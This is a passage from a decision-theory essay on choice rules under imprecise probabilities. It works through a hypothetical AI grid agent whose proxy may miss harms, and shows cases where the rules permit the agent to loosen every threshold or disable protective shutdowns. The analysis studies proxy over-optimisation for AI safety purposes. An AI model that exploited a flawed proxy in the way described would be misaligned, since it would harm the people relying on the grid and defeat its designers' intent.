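| Second | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | −1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

With probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, all three actions are worth 0.2. This weighting lies on the edge of the credal set, and E-admissibility permits the third action only if the set includes it. Maximality permits that action either way, and including the weighting doesn't change what maximality permits in any other decision. Allowing lotteries between the first two actions doesn't change this, because even without the edge point, each lottery fails to beat the third action under some weighting in the set. This example hardly matters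 to an engineer, who is unlikely to know whether a probability is exactly 0.4 or below it, so her refusal of B is the more practical case.

### The axioms

An axiom here is a condition on which options an agent may reject from different lists. Seidenfeld and colleagues give four groups of axioms and prove that E-admissibility satisfies all of them for credal sets of any shape.

Under the first group, adding options to the list never makes a rejected option permissible, and neither does removing other rejected options. The third is a technical continuity condition. The fourth concerns options that are at least as good as another in every state. For example, replacing an option with one that is at least as good in every state never makes a different, rejected option permissible.

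The second group contains the two axioms that separate the rules. Under Independence, an agent that rejects one option in favour of another must still do so after mixing each with a third option in the same proportion. Under Mixtures, an agent that would reject an option when every lottery is available must also reject it when lotteries are unavailable.

Maximin violates Independence. With p between 0.25 and 0.75, it ranks C, which is worth 0.4, above F, whose lowest value is 0.25. Replacing each option with a fair coin toss between that option and G reverses the ranking, because the toss between F and G is always worth 0.5, while the toss between C and G can be worth as little as 0.325.

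Maximality satisfies Independence but violates Mixtures. It permits C when the options are F, G and C, but rejects C when the toss between F and G is added.

Seidenfeld and colleagues also prove a near-converse. An agent that satisfies the axioms chooses as if it had a set of probability assignments, each paired with a way of valuing outcomes, and permitted any action that was best under at least one pair. The result falls slightly short of E-admissibility as defined here, because in some pairs the value of an outcome may vary a little from state to state. Decadt and colleagues credit the mathematician Jasper De Bock with giving a set of axioms for E-admissibility in 2020.

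The status of Mixtures is less settled than that of the other axioms. *An alternative approach to coherent choice functions* (2019) derives a basic set of axioms from judgements about which options are desirable and treats Mixtures as optional, so an agent can be coherent without satisfying it. A later argument for Mixtures starts from judgements that one matter is irrelevant to another, in a sense Seidenfeld suggested. De Bock (2021) reports in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* that such judgements have very strong consequences, which might support choice rules that satisfy Mixtures.

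The usual test of irrationality, vulnerability to a Dutch book, doesn't show which rule is better. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together lose money whatever happens. Schervish and colleagues show that none of the three rules leads to one, as long as the agent takes only bets that the rule strictly favours over not betting. If the bets lost money in every state, their total expected value would be negative under every weighting. At least one bet would therefore have a negative expected value under some admitted weighting, and no rule would strictly favour that bet.

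### Should a cautious agent give up its compromises?

The obvious objection to the lottery argument is that an expected value is an average, which is little help to an agent that may act only once. A utility company, for example, has one grid. If it follows the lottery that beats the costlier B, there is a 32% chance that it loosens every threshold. If it does so and hypothesis 2 is true, it loses 6 points, whereas the compromise would have limited the loss to 2.

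Defenders of E-admissibility can answer that the values already account for this. In the theory that von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed, lotteries define the scale. Valuing C at 0.4 means being indifferent between C and a 40% chance of an outcome worth 1, with 0 otherwise. Someone who prefers C to a fair coin toss between 1 and 0 must value C at more than 0.5, and E-admissibility permits C at that value. Likewise, if the engineers would rather accept a certain loss of 2 than a 32% chance of the larger loss, then −6 understates how bad the larger loss is. If they change it to −20, A is worth 10 − 30q, B is best when q is between 0.28 and 0.6, and E-admissibility permits B.

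This answer is sound if the values were measured to reflect preferences between lotteries. An agent's values are more likely to come from human ratings or test scores, which nobody has checked against such preferences. A rating of −6 may mean only that a reviewer thought the outcome very bad. E-admissibility may therefore reject a compromise only because the numbers are inaccurate. If the two rules disagree about an action, a designer should check the extreme values before discarding the action.

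The lottery may also be unavailable. A grid operator is unlikely to approve software that loosens safety thresholds at random, and an agent may be unable to commit to the result of a draw. If the lottery is available, both rules reject the compromise. If it isn't, the argument relies on a comparison with something the agent cannot do. The Mixtures axiom still requires rejecting the compromise, but a cautious designer has little reason to accept the axiom in that case.

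Levi's own reason for rejecting C is that no admitted opinion recommends it, so the agent would choose something else however it resolved its doubt. This reason doesn't depend on lotteries. But the agent has to act before it resolves the doubt, and C is attractive because it does tolerably well either way. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) similarly argues that a rational agent facing unknown probabilities should aim for robustness, and that robust choice depends on which alternatives are available and may legitimately violate standard consistency conditions. If he is right, an axiom that links choices from different lists needs a separate defence.

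For an agent with rough values and no acceptable lottery, maximality is the safer of the two rules. It permits the compromise, and the agent can still reject a poor one at a later step, whereas E-admissibility removes it at the start. The same difference can arise with asking a human, which, like a partial measure such as B, can be best under no weighting. The drawback of maximality is that it permits more actions, so the agent has more to choose between at the later step.

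Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, propose a rule between E-admissibility and maximality. They picture the credal set as a committee of experts. As under maximality, an action is permissible if, for each rival, some expert judges it at least as good, but the opinions of the experts used in these comparisons may differ by at most ε. The rule reduces to E-admissibility at ε = 0 and to maximality when ε is large enough.

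Jansen and colleagues test the rule on a version of Seidenfeld's example with p between 0.3 and 0.8 and a second compromise, which pays 0.6 if the event occurs and about 0.31 if it doesn't. Both compromises guarantee an expected value of at least 0.4, so maximin cannot choose between them, and E-admissibility rejects both. Of the four values of ε they try (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6), the second compromise passes at 0.2 and above, and C passes only at 0.6. The rule therefore shows which compromise is closer to being E-admissible. But an agent who uses it to decide which actions to permit must choose a value for ε, and cannot derive one from the payoffs or the credal set.

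## How the credal set is fixed, and what its size decides

E-admissibility and maximality require a credal set but no pessimism weight. For the grid agent, the engineers specify this set by giving the lowest and highest q they consider reasonable. Suppose they agree on 0.2 for the lowest but are still arguing about the highest.

| Upper end of the range | Permissible set under both rules |
|---|---|
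| below 7/12 | A |
| 7/12 or more, but below 3/4 | A, B |
| 3/4 or more | A, B, O |

The Hurwicz score changed its choice at the same two values of the pessimism weight a because, for these three actions, the score at a equals the expected value at q = a, and a new action becomes permissible when the range first reaches a q at which that action is best. Moving the upper end of the range from 0.58 to 0.59 therefore matters as much as moving the pessimism weight by the same amount.

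Still, raising the pessimism weight replaces a bold action with a cautious one, whereas raising the upper end adds the cautious action and keeps the bold one. The engineers now set two ends instead of one weight, and only raising the lower end can remove A. If the upper end is 0.8, A drops out once the lower end passes 7/12, and B once it passes 3/4.

An advantage of using a range is that evidence can bear on it. If an audit finds that few past proxies missed a harm, that is a reason to lower the upper end. No audit could show that a pessimism weight of 0.7 is too high, because the weight describes an attitude rather than the proxy.

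Which actions are permissible depends on where the range lies as well as how wide it is. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) measures the imprecision of a credal set as half the largest distance between any two of its members. The ranges 0.2–0.5 and 0.6–0.9 are equally imprecise on that measure, but the grid agent may choose only A under the lower range and only B or O under the higher one.

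### Why the proxy's best action survives

Neither E-admissibility nor maximality guarantees that an agent with several value hypotheses will stop over-optimising its proxy. If the credal set contains a weighting that favours the proxy heavily enough, the action that scores highest on the proxy is best under that weighting, so both rules permit it.

Suppose the proxy's best action beats a rival by m points if the proxy is right and trails it by d points if the proxy misses a harm. If q is the probability that the proxy misses a harm, that action's expected score is at least as high as the rival's whenever q is at most m/(m + d). For A against B, m is 7 and d is 5, so the threshold is 7/12.

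A larger payoff under the proxy makes an action harder to exclude, because it raises m and with it the lower end of the range that the engineers would need. This is unwelcome because exploits of a faulty proxy tend to have a large payoff if the proxy is right and a large loss if it misses a harm. Suppose someone adds a fourth option, D, which disables the protective shutdowns altogether and is worth 40 if the proxy is right and −60 if it misses a harm. D is best for every q up to 5/14, or about 0.36, so with q between 0.2 and 0.7 both rules permit it, although its expected value at q = 0.7 is −30.

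The same thing happens when the agent chooses how hard to push. Let x be its effort, which can be any number from zero upwards. Effort is worth x if the proxy is right and x − x²/2 if it misses a harm, so that the harm grows faster than the benefit. The expected value is

(1 − q)x + q(x − x²/2) = x − qx²/2.

Expected utility is highest where its slope, 1 − qx, is zero, so the best effort x is 1/q. If q ranges from 0.2 to 0.5, E-admissibility permits any effort from 2 to 5.

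Maximality permits the same range of efforts, from 2 to 5. The difference in expected value between effort y and effort x is (y − x)(1 − q(x + y)/2). If x is below 2, a slightly larger y makes both factors positive for every q up to 0.5, so y beats x. If x is above 5, a slightly smaller y makes both factors negative for every q from 0.2 up, so y beats x. If x is from 2 to 5, no single y beats it for every q from 0.2 to 0.5.

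The lower end of the range sets the limit on effort, as the following table shows for an upper end of 0.5.

| Lower end of q | Highest permitted effort | Its value if the proxy is right | Its value if the proxy misses a harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 | −7.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | −40 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | −4,900 |

As the lower end approaches zero, the limit disappears. Maximin, by contrast, uses only q = 0.5, where the expected value is lowest, so it gives an effort of 2 whatever the lower end is.

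So a designer who fears over-optimisation has to defend a minimum weight on harm, which may be harder than defending a maximum. Engineers who have tested a proxy for months will want the credal set to include the opinion that the proxy is almost certainly fine. An agent may then behave exactly like the fixed-proxy maximiser that Marklund and colleagues warn about. An unlisted harm is worse, because the agent in effect gives it zero weight under every weighting in the set.

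### Asking people for bounds

The simplest way to fix the range is to ask an engineer for the lowest and highest q she finds reasonable, or for the prices at which she would buy and sell a bet. If she would pay up to 0.2 for a ticket that pays 1 if the proxy misses a harm, and would sell the same ticket only for 0.7 or more, her range is 0.2 to 0.7.

She does not have to give an exact upper end, because any value from 0.59 to 0.74 gives the same permissible set. Once the agent has computed the thresholds, she only needs to say whether a weight above 3/4 would be unreasonable. But if the agent shows her the thresholds, she can choose her answer to get the action she wants.

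When there is more than one expert, someone also has to choose how to combine their answers. For example, one engineer might give a range of 0.2 to 0.5 and another 0.4 to 0.8.

| Method of combining | Resulting range | Permissible set |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only what both accept | 0.4–0.5 | A |
| Average the endpoints | 0.3–0.65 | A, B |
| Keep everything either accepts | 0.2–0.8 | A, B, O |

If a credal set is pictured as a committee, no member's opinion should be dropped, which is a reason to use the last method. But that method also lets the least informed member widen the range for everyone. Elicitation therefore still requires choosing two endpoints and a rule for combining them.

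### Cut-offs on likelihood

Data can replace some of this judgement. In *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982) proposed grading probability distributions by reliability and using only those that reach a chosen level to make decisions. Machine learning researchers now use a statistical version that grades each model by its relative likelihood, which is the probability it gives to the observed data divided by the probability the best-fitting model gives to them. The credal set contains every model whose relative likelihood is at least α, a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 only the best-fitting model remains, and as α approaches 0 the set grows to include every model.

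The grid engineers could apply this to an audit. Suppose they examine ten earlier proxies of the same kind and find that four missed a harm. If each proxy independently had probability q of missing a harm, the probability of this record is proportional to q⁴(1 − q)⁶, which is highest at q = 0.4. Dividing this expression by its value at q = 0.4 gives the relative likelihood of each q.

| Cut-off α | Range of q | Permissible set |
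|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.35–0.45 | A |
| 0.15 | 0.15–0.70 | A, B |
| 0.04 | 0.10–0.77 | A, B, O |

Wilks' theorem, a standard approximation, converts cut-offs into confidence levels. With one unknown quantity, a cut-off of 0.15 corresponds to roughly 95% confidence and 0.04 to roughly 99%. Both levels are conventional, and whether the agent may leave the grid alone depends on which one the engineers use. A cut-off of 0.95 corresponds to only about 25% confidence, so it is not a 95% guarantee.

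*Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) shows how a high cut-off can exclude the true value, using ten draws from a fair coin, six of which came up heads. The best-fitting chance of heads is 0.6, and the set for α = 0.9 excludes the true value of 0.5 because its relative likelihood is about 0.82. A low enough α would include the true value but make the set wider.

Machine-learning researchers describe this as a trade-off between coverage (how often the set contains the true distribution) and efficiency (how narrow the set is). According to *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), a user can tune α "to the desired operating point". That is sound engineering, but the user still has to decide which point is desired.

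In practice, researchers often choose α for purposes other than deciding which actions are permissible. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, compare several image classifiers that give each label a range of probabilities. For two earlier methods they set α at 0.95, because that value had worked best at detecting images unlike the training data. That value may not work well for deciding which actions an agent may take.

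More data makes the choice of α less important. If the engineers had audited 100 proxies and found 40 failures, every α above about 0.001 would permit only A. Löhr and colleagues build this effect into their method, which counts how many training examples resemble the case at hand. A candidate distribution stays in the set if its divergence from the local best estimate is at most ln(1/α)/e, where e is the amount of nearby evidence, so doubling the evidence halves the permitted divergence.

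They tested the method on images of blood cells corrupted at five levels of severity. As the corruption grew worse and the classifiers' accuracy fell, the older methods' sets barely widened, while the new method's sets widened substantially. Most of the older methods base the width of the set on disagreement between models trained on the same data, and such models can all be confident about an image unlike any in that data. This matters for proxies because strong optimisation leads an agent to unfamiliar outputs.

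A wider set protects the agent only if its decision rule makes it more cautious in response. Löhr and colleagues use a form of maximin that also gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. In one experiment, a simulated driver could take a safe detour or a short route across hazardous cells. The short route had the higher average reward but led to a crash in about 27% of drives. The agent with credal sets never crashed, but an agent that used the best-fitting probabilities drove into the hazard when the data contained no crashes, even though it gave the same extra weight to bad outcomes.

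Neither E-admissibility nor maximality would have ruled out the short route. With no recorded crash, the credal set includes a crash probability of zero, under which the short route is clearly best. The short route also has the better average outcome under the true crash probability, and both rules compare averages. Löhr and colleagues themselves criticise such rules because they may accept a known, severe risk.

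### Sets that widen with the stakes

Another approach bases the size of the credal set on the stakes of the decision. In *Confidence and decision*, Brian Hill (2013) starts from the maxim that the higher the stakes, the more confidence an agent needs in a probability judgement before using it to decide. He represents the agent's confidence by a nested family of credal sets. Fewer judgements hold throughout a larger set, and those that do are the ones the agent is more confident about (Hill 2022).

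The three ranges from the audit can serve as such a family. The judgement that q is below 0.5 holds only in the narrowest range. The judgement that q is below 3/4 also holds in the middle range but not the widest. The engineers might use the narrowest range on a test network, the middle one for a single district and the widest for the national grid.

Widening the credal set as the stakes rise makes a maximin agent more careful, which is sensible. The agent loosens every threshold on the test network (A), loosens a few lines in the district (B) and does nothing to the national grid (O). Under E-admissibility or maximality, widening the credal set leaves the agent less constrained, because the permissible set grows from {A} to {A, B} to {A, B, O} across the three cases. Higher stakes make caution permissible, but the agent may still loosen every threshold in the country.

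This isn't a mistake if the permissible set only describes what the agent's confidence supports. In the theory of *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill 2016), an agent's preferences are indeterminate exactly when her confidence in the relevant beliefs doesn't match the stakes. The national grid engineers prefer B to O only if they are confident enough that q is below 3/4. They aren't, so they have no preference between the two, and something other than the rule has to decide between them.

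A credal set that varies with the stakes needs a measure of the stakes and a function that specifies how much confidence each level requires. Hill calls this function a cautiousness coefficient. It represents the decision-maker's attitude to choosing with limited confidence, so it resembles the pessimism weight. Its advantages over that weight are that one function covers many decisions, so a designer can check it for consistency across them, and that she can set it before knowing which action it will favour in a particular case. But the evidence about the proxy does not determine which function she should use.

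### What behaviour cannot rule out

All these methods assume that some weightings fit the evidence better than others. The audit met this condition because a person had already labelled each past proxy according to whether it missed a harm. An agent that only watches people act has no such labels, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that it can rule out little without them.

They prove that any objective fits any behaviour under some way of planning, and they also construct three peculiar explanations that fit whatever a person does. These are the three explanations for a grid operator who always checks a line by hand before restoring power.

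- She wants nothing at all and follows a fixed routine.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and does it.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and always chooses the worst action by her own standard.

A preference for simplicity favours these explanations. Each needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code, so each is close to the shortest explanation possible. A realistic account of the operator's aims, habits and mistakes is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann describe these results as semi-formal, because the length of an explanation depends on the programming language and someone could design a language that favours the realistic account. They argue that no reasonable language would do so.

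A likelihood cut-off cannot exclude any of these explanations, whatever the value of α, because each predicts the operator's behaviour perfectly and so has a relative likelihood of 1.

If the agent admits every weighting over its list of hypotheses, both rules become very weak. Maximality then permits every action that no other single action beats under every hypothesis. E-admissibility also excludes any action that a lottery over actions beats under every hypothesis. On the grid, both rules permit A, B and O.

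The result is worse if the list includes an objective and its exact opposite, which the agent has no grounds to tell apart, according to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. An action that beats another under one of these objectives loses to it under the other, so no action beats another under both. When the two objectives have equal weight, every action has an expected value of zero and ties for best. Both rules therefore permit every action, including those that everyone involved would call sabotage.

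Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that people already share some of the normative assumptions needed to narrow the list, because they often agree about when someone is behaving irrationally. A designer can use that agreement to remove the perverse operator from the list, or to require a minimum weight on the hypothesis that the operator wants the lights to stay on. Such assumptions are easy to defend in extreme cases, but the range of q depends on cases where they are harder to defend, such as when two engineers disagree about whether an operator's extra checks express concern for safety or just habit.

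### One outlying weighting

In online debates in 2026, critics of maximality also objected that a single weighting at the edge of the credal set can stop the rule from preferring one action to another, however strongly the other weightings support that preference. Suppose the grid agent can choose only between A and doing nothing (O). If q ranges from 0 to 0.62, A is worth at least 0.08 throughout, so the agent must choose it. Extending the range to 0.63 makes O permissible, because the value of A is slightly negative (−0.08) at q = 0.63, even though it is 10 at q = 0.

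The critics add that maximality is both too sensitive and not sensitive enough. Moving the upper end of the credal set from 0.62 to 0.63 changes which actions are permissible, but moving it from 0.63 to 1 has no further effect. If the boundary of the set is vague, it is also unclear which side of this threshold the agent is on. The same objection applies to E-admissibility, because the two rules agree when there are only two actions.

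The philosopher Andreas Mogensen discusses a choice between a charity that prevents malaria and one that grants wishes to ill children. Saving lives may affect population size and politics in ways that nobody can foresee, according to *Summary*, a forum post about his working paper *Maximal Cluelessness*. If these long-run effects outweigh the immediate ones and the evidence doesn't settle whether they are good or bad overall, maximality permits donating to either charity.

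Mogensen himself doubts that conclusion. In the discussion below the post, he suggests that maximality gives the unfavourable probability functions "too much of a say", and that the standard models of imprecise belief have too little structure. He and David Thorstad had looked at rules inspired by voting theory, which consider how much of the credal set favours each action, but were not convinced.

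Some critics want preferences that come in degrees. A simple way to get them is to compare the midpoint of each action's range of expected values. With q from 0 to 0.63, A's midpoint is 4.96 and O's is 0, so the agent has strong but incomplete reason to choose A. The verdict then changes gradually as the boundary moves.

But this midpoint is a Hurwicz score applied to expected values, with the pessimism weight set to one half. With two hypotheses, it is also the expected value at the middle of the range, here q = 0.315, so the agent is again maximising with one precise weighting, which the engineers adopted a range to avoid. With more hypotheses, adding the same side effect to both of two actions can reverse their ranking. Other graded rules may avoid these defects, but anyone using one must decide how much to count a weighting that ranks the actions differently from the others.

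Defenders of maximality reply that nothing in a credal set marks one member as an outlier, since each weighting is there because the evidence fails to exclude it. The engineers should leave out q = 0.63 if they find it less credible than the rest; otherwise they have no basis for discounting it. A participant in the discussion of Mogensen's paper adds that any single way of averaging the admitted opinions may be arbitrary. On this view, a vague boundary is a smaller fault than false precision because it misstates less of what the agent knows.

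The defenders are right that discounting needs a reason, but their reply is less helpful to a programmer, who has to store a specific number as the upper end. She can check whether the vagueness matters. With all three actions available, it doesn't matter for an upper end of "about 0.65", which is safely between 7/12 and 3/4, but "about 0.75" leaves open whether the agent may do nothing. When it does matter, she can use the larger set, since that never rejects an action the smaller one would permit.

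Whether the veto is welcome depends on who holds the outlying opinion. When most engineers trust the proxy, one sceptic is enough to keep inaction permissible. But when most of them fear a blackout and put q between 0.6 and 0.9, it remains permissible to loosen every threshold if just one optimist puts q at 0.5.

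## Picking one action from the permissible set

When q ranges from 0.2 to 0.7, both rules permit the grid agent to loosen every threshold (A) or only a few (B). The agent can't do both, so the choice must depend on something other than these rules.

Whether it matters which of the two permissible actions is picked depends on what permissibility means. Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (2015) distinguishes two readings. On the strong reading, all the actions a rule permits are equally good. On the weak reading, the rule implies only that the rejected actions should not be chosen. The remaining actions need not be equally good, just as a vegetarian who rules out the meat dishes on a menu need not like the other dishes equally.

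Only the weak reading fits A and B. If the two were equally good, a bonus of a tenth of a point for choosing B would make B the better choice. But both actions are still permissible with that bonus, because each still does better than the other somewhere in the range.

### Picking freely or at random

A person can just pick one action, but a program has to follow some procedure. If its designer doesn't specify one, the choice will depend on something accidental, such as the order of the list. A random draw at least makes the procedure explicit. Shao (2025) writes in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions* that people often dismiss such draws as irrational, and that even those who accept them for symmetrical options usually see them as one of many equally good methods. A and B are not symmetrical, and a fair coin gives the utility company an even chance of having every threshold on its network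 loosened.

The designer must also choose the odds for the draw. Equal odds are less neutral than they seem because they depend on how she lists the actions. If she replaces B with two versions, one for a few northern lines and one for a few southern lines, each with the same values as B, the chance of drawing A falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Equal weights on the hypotheses likewise depend on how the hypotheses are listed.

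A random draw among permissible actions can itself be impermissible under these rules. Jansen and colleagues prove that a lottery is E-admissible only if every action it might select is best under the same admitted weighting. A coin toss between A and B meets this condition because they tie for best at q = 7/12. It would not meet it if the credal set contained only 0.2 and 0.7.

If the engineers widen the range to 0.2–0.8, doing nothing (O) also becomes permissible. No value of q makes all three actions best. Choosing among them with equal probability is worth 4.33 if the proxy is right and −2.33 if it misses a harm. Choosing A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8 is worth 4.4 and −2, which is better in both cases.

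### Letting the proxy decide

A designer might instead rank the permissible actions by a second criterion, and the proxy is an obvious candidate because the agent already has it. A scores 10 on the proxy and B scores 3, so the agent chooses A and loosens every threshold. Ranking by the proxy relies on the rule to remove the worst actions first, which neither rule does reliably. When the list included option D, which disables the protective shutdowns, both rules permitted it, and the agent would now choose it. When the agent could choose any effort from 2 to 5, it would now choose 5.

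With two hypotheses, the chosen action is always best at the lowest admitted q. To see why, suppose the agent picks an action c by its proxy score, although another permissible action a is worth more at the lowest q. The proxy score is an action's expected value at q = 0, so c is worth at least as much as a there. Expected values are straight lines in q, so c's line must fall relative to a's as q increases and stay below it throughout the admitted range. Then a is worth more than c under every admitted weighting, and both rules would have rejected c.

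The grid agent therefore acts as if it had adopted q = 0.2 and maximised expected value. The engineers who fear a blackout can raise the upper end of the range by any amount without changing what the agent does. This is the Goodhart problem again, and its only limit is the minimum weight on harm that someone has been able to defend.

A criterion unrelated to the proxy would avoid this. For example, a rule that prefers the action that changes fewer thresholds selects B. The designer then has to justify that criterion, since it alone decides between A and B.

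### Levi's security test

Levi adds a second stage. As Bradley describes it, the agent first discards every action that is not E-admissible and then applies maximin to the rest. A's lowest value is −1.2 and B's is 0.2, so the agent chooses B and loosens only a few thresholds.

This sets the pessimism weight to 1, but only among actions that passed the first stage. The result differs from plain maximin when the action that maximin would choose is not E-admissible. Among Seidenfeld's options, for example, maximin would choose C, which is always worth 0.4, over F and G, which can each be worth as little as 0.25, but C is not E-admissible.

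| Options offered | E-admissible | Chosen after the security test |
|---|---|---|
| F and C | F, C | C |
| G and C | G, C | C |
| F, G and C | F, G | F or G |

C wins against either rival alone but loses when both are present. E-admissibility on its own also permits C in each pair and rejects it from the three. The security test adds a new fault, because F is now permissible from all three options but not from the pair with C. This violates the axiom that adding options never makes a rejected one permissible. Bradley calls this axiom contraction consistency, and E-admissibility and maximality both satisfy it.

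Bradley gives a version without a tie, using a coin of unknown bias. The agent can have 3 for certain or a bet that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails. It takes the 3. Someone then offers, as a third option, a bet that loses 1 on heads and pays 8 on tails. At every possible bias, at least one of the two bets has an expected value above 3, so the sure 3 is no longer E-admissible. The first bet has the better worst case of the two, so adding the second bet makes the agent switch from the 3 to the first bet.

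The same thing can happen on the grid. The engineers could add an action T, which tightens every threshold. T is worth −4 if the proxy is right, because it causes more outages, and 5 if the proxy misses a harm, so its expected value is −4 + 9q. T is worth more than B whenever q is above 7/13, and A is worth more than B whenever q is below 7/12. These ranges overlap and cover every value of q, so B is never best, and only A and T are E-admissible. The security test selects A, because A's lowest expected value is −1.2 and T's is −2.2, at q = 0.2. Adding T, a precaution, therefore changes the agent's choice from loosening a few thresholds to loosening all of them.

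Levi can explain the switch. Once T is available, B is not best under any admitted opinion, and on his account security matters only among actions that are best under some admitted opinion. Nehring's view that robust choice legitimately depends on the available alternatives also supports the switch to some extent. But the agent gets little security from a test that leaves it with a lowest value of −1.2 when 0.2 was available. Whoever draws up the shortlist could also steer the agent's choice by adding actions that the agent will never take.

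Using maximality for the first stage avoids the reversal, because B stays permissible when T is added. However, the maximin choice is always maximal, so the two stages together select the same action as maximin alone, and the first stage is unnecessary.

### Measuring how much of the credal set supports an action

Another approach measures how much of the credal set makes each action best. Jansen and colleagues define two such measures for an E-admissible action. Its maximal extent is the largest distance between any two weightings under which it is best. Its uniform extent is based on the largest symmetrical block of weightings, centred on one of them, that fits inside the region where the action is best. Computing the maximal extent takes one linear program per hypothesis, while the uniform extent takes only one in total.

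On the grid, A is best from 0.2 to 7/12 and B is best from 7/12 to 0.7. The maximal extents of A and B are about 0.38 and 0.12, and their uniform extents are half as large, so both measures favour A. The measures can disagree when there are more hypotheses, since a long, thin region has a large maximal extent but a small uniform extent, because only a small block fits inside it. Jansen and colleagues advise looking at both.

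They interpret the maximal extent as showing how far experts can differ while still agreeing that an action is best. This is useful because an action with a large extent can remain best despite a sizeable error in q. But when two actions divide the range between them, choosing the one with the larger extent is the same as maximising expected value with a single precise weighting, which may be one that nobody on the engineering team holds. That weighting is the midpoint of the range, where the action with the longer stretch is always best. Here the midpoint is q = 0.45, where A is worth 2.8 and B is worth 1.2.

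With three or more actions, the equivalence can fail. The method picks the action that is best on the largest share of the range of q, even if that share is less than half. Suppose q ranges from 0.4 to 1, and O is best on a stretch of length 0.25, A on about 0.18 and B on about 0.17. O has the most support, but B is best at the midpoint, 0.7.

Such elections are vulnerable to vote splitting. With q from 0.4 to 0.7, A has about 0.18 of support and B about 0.12. Now add a near-copy of A that loosens all but a handful of thresholds and is worth 9.5 if the proxy is right and −5.5 if it misses a harm. Support becomes 0.10 for A, 0.09 for the near-copy and 0.11 for B, so B wins. Adding an option similar to A has made the agent switch from loosening every threshold to loosening a few.

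The tally also depends on the scale used to measure the range. If the range is 0.2–0.74, A's stretch is longer than B's when the engineers use probabilities (0.38 against 0.16), but B's is longer when they use odds, q/(1 − q) (1.45 against 1.15). Treating equal lengths of q as equally important is a judgement about how to weigh the admitted opinions, which the credal set was supposed to make unnecessary. The tally amounts to a precise weighting when there are two actions, and to a voting rule that needs its own justification when there are more.

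### Applying the rules to ways of picking

A designer could also use E-admissibility or maximality to choose a way of picking. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, tests decision theories like this, and counts it against a theory if someone using it to choose a decision theory would not choose that same theory. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, apply the test to plans that name one action for each decision the agent might face, which they call picking strategies. The agent doesn't yet know which decision it will face, and it values each plan by the outcomes of the actions the plan names.

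Maximin fails this test. In another example with Ellsberg's urn, where only the number of red balls is known, a fair coin determines which of two choices the agent will face.

- She can have £10 if the ball is red, or a sure £1 plus another £10 if it is black.
- She can have a sure £1 plus another £10 if the ball is red or yellow, or £10 if it is black or yellow.

Maximin selects the bet on red in one case and the bet on black or yellow in the other. Whatever colour the ball is, the plan to make these choices has an expected payoff of £5 before the coin lands, and the plan to make the opposite choice in each case has an expected payoff of £6. Maximin therefore ranks the second plan above the first, even though the first is the only plan that follows maximin in both cases.

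Levi's two-stage rule has the same problem. Both options are E-admissible in each choice, so the security test selects the maximin option each time. But no single proportion of black balls makes both selected options best, so the plan of choosing both is not E-admissible.

E-admissibility and maximality do better, because some plans that comply with them in each decision are also permissible when the rules are applied to whole plans. The agent can follow such a plan by adopting one admitted weighting and maximising expected value under it in every decision. Other compliant plans are not permissible when judged as wholes. Suppose the grid agent is equally likely to face either of two networks. In one, it can choose between A and B. In the other, partial loosening is impossible, so it must choose between A and O. With q from 0.2 to 0.7, every available action is permissible in both cases.

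| Plan | Expected value | At q = 0.2 | At q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, but O over A | 5 − 8q | 3.4 | −0.6 |
| Toss a fair coin in either case | 5.75 − 9q | 3.95 | −0.55 |
| B over A, but A over O | 6.5 − 10q | 4.5 | −0.5 |

The last plan beats the other two under every admitted weighting, so both rules reject those two. No single q supports both picks in the top row, because one requires q to be at most 7/12 and the other requires it to be at least 5/8. Using the coin would require A to tie with both B and O at the same q, which never happens.

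Pettigrew and colleagues show that this is typical. If the agent regards the decision it will face as irrelevant to the hypotheses, E-admissibility permits a plan only when a single admitted weighting makes the plan's pick best in every decision that has some chance of arising. They prove a similar result for maximality under the stronger assumptions that the agent has a precise probability for each decision it might face and that ties for best have no chance of arising. Random picking usually fails because it gives every permissible action some chance, and one weighting rarely makes them all best. The result also covers an agent that doesn't toss a coin but has precise probabilities for how it will pick, giving each permissible action some chance.

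This conflicts with Levi's claim that an agent need not use the same probability in two separate choices. When applied to plans, his own rule requires her to. Pettigrew and colleagues accept that the agent's opinions may still be indeterminate, but she has to pick as if she were using a single weighting. They leave open how far this differs from the more familiar position that evidence permits several precise weightings and each agent must adopt one.

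The argument's force depends on whether the agent should care about decisions it won't face, which Pettigrew and colleagues acknowledge is open to doubt. An agent that knows it is choosing between A and B gains nothing from having a consistent plan for A and O. But if a designer installs the same program on a thousand networks, many of them will offer one choice and many the other, so the losses in the table are real averages. The argument then gives her a good reason not to build in a coin toss.

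The result for maximality is also less secure than the table suggests, because it depends on the two decisions being about equally likely. If the agent can't choose among plans by lottery, the last plan beats the other two throughout the range only when the chance of facing A and B is between about 0.46 and 0.60. An agent whose estimate of that chance ran from 0.3 to 0.7 would not prefer any single plan throughout, and maximality would permit all three. Someone who can't assign a single probability to the proxy missing a harm may well be unable to assign one to facing A and B.

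Pettigrew and colleagues consider letting the method of picking be imprecise too, such as tossing a coin of unknown bias. Maximality can permit this, but the extension of E-admissibility they suggest rejects it. They doubt that anyone could implement such a method, and an agent that learned the coin's bias would lose the benefit.

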